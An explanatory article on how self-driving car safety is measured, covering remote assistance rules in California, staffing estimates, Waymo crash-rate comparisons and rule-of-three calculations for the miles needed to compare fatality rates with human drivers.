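Drivers don't always take over. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live motorway lanes in Florida and Arizona in October 2025. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both drivers died. Tesla's reports to the US regulator confirm that a driver assistance system was engaged, but the company redacted the software version and the account of each crash. If neither driver intervened, both journeys would count as successes when measured by interventions alone.

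### Help from people elsewhere

A remote assistant advises a driverless car while the car's software keeps control, whereas a remote driver can steer or brake. Remote driving needs a fast, reliable connection, but delays matter less for advice because the car can usually stop while it waits.

California regulates remote drivers and remote assistants differently. Remote drivers need a permit, a licence for the type of vehicle and a driving record free of certain violations. Assistants need training, and the company must keep records of their driving licences. The DMV dropped a plan to require individual permits for assistants. Developers had argued that assistants don't drive, and the DMV also cited frequent turnover in the job.

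The DMV does not require companies to report how often their cars ask for advice. If an assistant gets a car moving again without driving it, the stop doesn't count as an immobilisation. The DMV also dropped a proposal that applicants state how many people would retrieve stranded vehicles, where they would be based and how quickly they would respond. Companies had objected that these details change with the size and area of the service. A driverless fleet can therefore report few immobilisations while relying on a large support staff.

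The staff needed at any moment can be estimated as

people busy = cars on the road × requests per car per hour × minutes per request / 60

If 1,000 cars each ask for help twice an hour and a request takes one minute, about 33 people are busy at any time. But requests can come in bursts, and if all 1,000 cars ask at once, those 33 people need about half an hour to answer them. During a large power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped on the road because the traffic lights had failed. The State Assembly reports that the cars eventually completed their trips and that Waymo later updated the software. An average request rate would be little help in predicting such an event.

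Some requirements for human support are stricter. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and to direct their cars to leave an area within two minutes if emergency officials close it. These rules set a minimum standard for support but don't measure how much the cars depend on it.

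### Crashes without a driver

Crash rates avoid many of the problems with intervention counts. A collision can happen whether or not anyone takes over, and in a driverless car no supervisor is there to prevent it. But crash rates are hard to compare with those of human drivers, because companies report even trivial contacts while human drivers often report nothing.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, dealt with this by reading the description of each driverless crash and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the crashes involving highly automated vehicles, including those with a human on board, were definitely or possibly serious enough. The researchers then compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years:

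| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Running into the back of another vehicle | 91% lower |
| Another vehicle running into the back | 40% lower |

The last row is notable because a car that brakes without reason might be expected to get hit from behind more often. The comparison may understate Waymo's advantage, because the human rate includes only crashes that people reported, while Waymo's includes every crash that the researchers thought people should report. However, the method depends on the researchers' judgement and on written descriptions of the crashes, and Waymo supplied its own mileage. The results also apply only to the driverless cars studied, so they are not evidence about Tesla or about how Waymo performs on new kinds of road.

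### How many miles are enough?

Rare events need far more driving. If a car has r events per mile on average, and events occur independently, the probability of none in n miles is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without an event, the 95% upper limit is therefore the same as for mistakes that a gate misses:

r < 3/n

For example, Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence on FSD in Europe, reports that the company's engineering fleet drove 793,000 supervised miles in eight countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to FSD. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of such collisions at one every 264,000 miles. That is about 20 times the rate of major collisions that Tesla reports for North America, so the European test was far too short to confirm the North American figure. The test also had trained staff at the wheel. According to EVwire,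 Tesla's evidence also covers driving by about 70,000 European customers between April and August 2026, which may eventually provide a better test.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this calculation to deaths caused by self-driving cars. With a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. The rate is now about 1.1, so the distance has hardly changed. It increases if any deaths occur:

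| Deaths observed | Upper limit on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.1 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 273 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 572 million |

Waymo's 61.5 million miles in California fall far short of the figure in the top row. Even if no one had died in those miles, the upper limit would be 4.9 deaths per 100 million miles, more than four times the national rate. According to the California State Assembly, self-driving car companies had reported two deaths to the national regulator between 2021 and June 2026. If both had happened within Waymo's 61.5 million miles, the upper limit would be 10.2. In either case, Waymo's true death rate could be lower or higher than that of human drivers.

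This comparison is rough. It would count a death against Waymo even if another driver caused the crash. The national rate also includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo has driven mainly in cities. The calculation assumes that the cars drive equally well throughout, but companies update their software many times over hundreds of millions of miles. Injury crashes are common enough to give useful results much sooner, although a lower injury rate doesn't guarantee a lower death rate.

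### Failures without a crash

Some serious mistakes never appear in crash statistics. In January 2023, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the state to reject Waymo's plan for a citywide commercial service. The California State Assembly reports that the authority cited emergency calls about self-driving cars that drove erratically or blocked traffic, in some cases apparently for hours. Many of those stops might now count as immobilisations, but erratic driving that ends without a collision is harder to record.

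If a driverless car enters a road closed for construction, hits nothing and gets out by itself, the trip adds miles to its record but no crash or immobilisation. It adds no takeover either, because nobody is at the wheel. Of California's new reports, the notice of noncompliance is the most likely to include such a mistake, but only if a police officer sees it.
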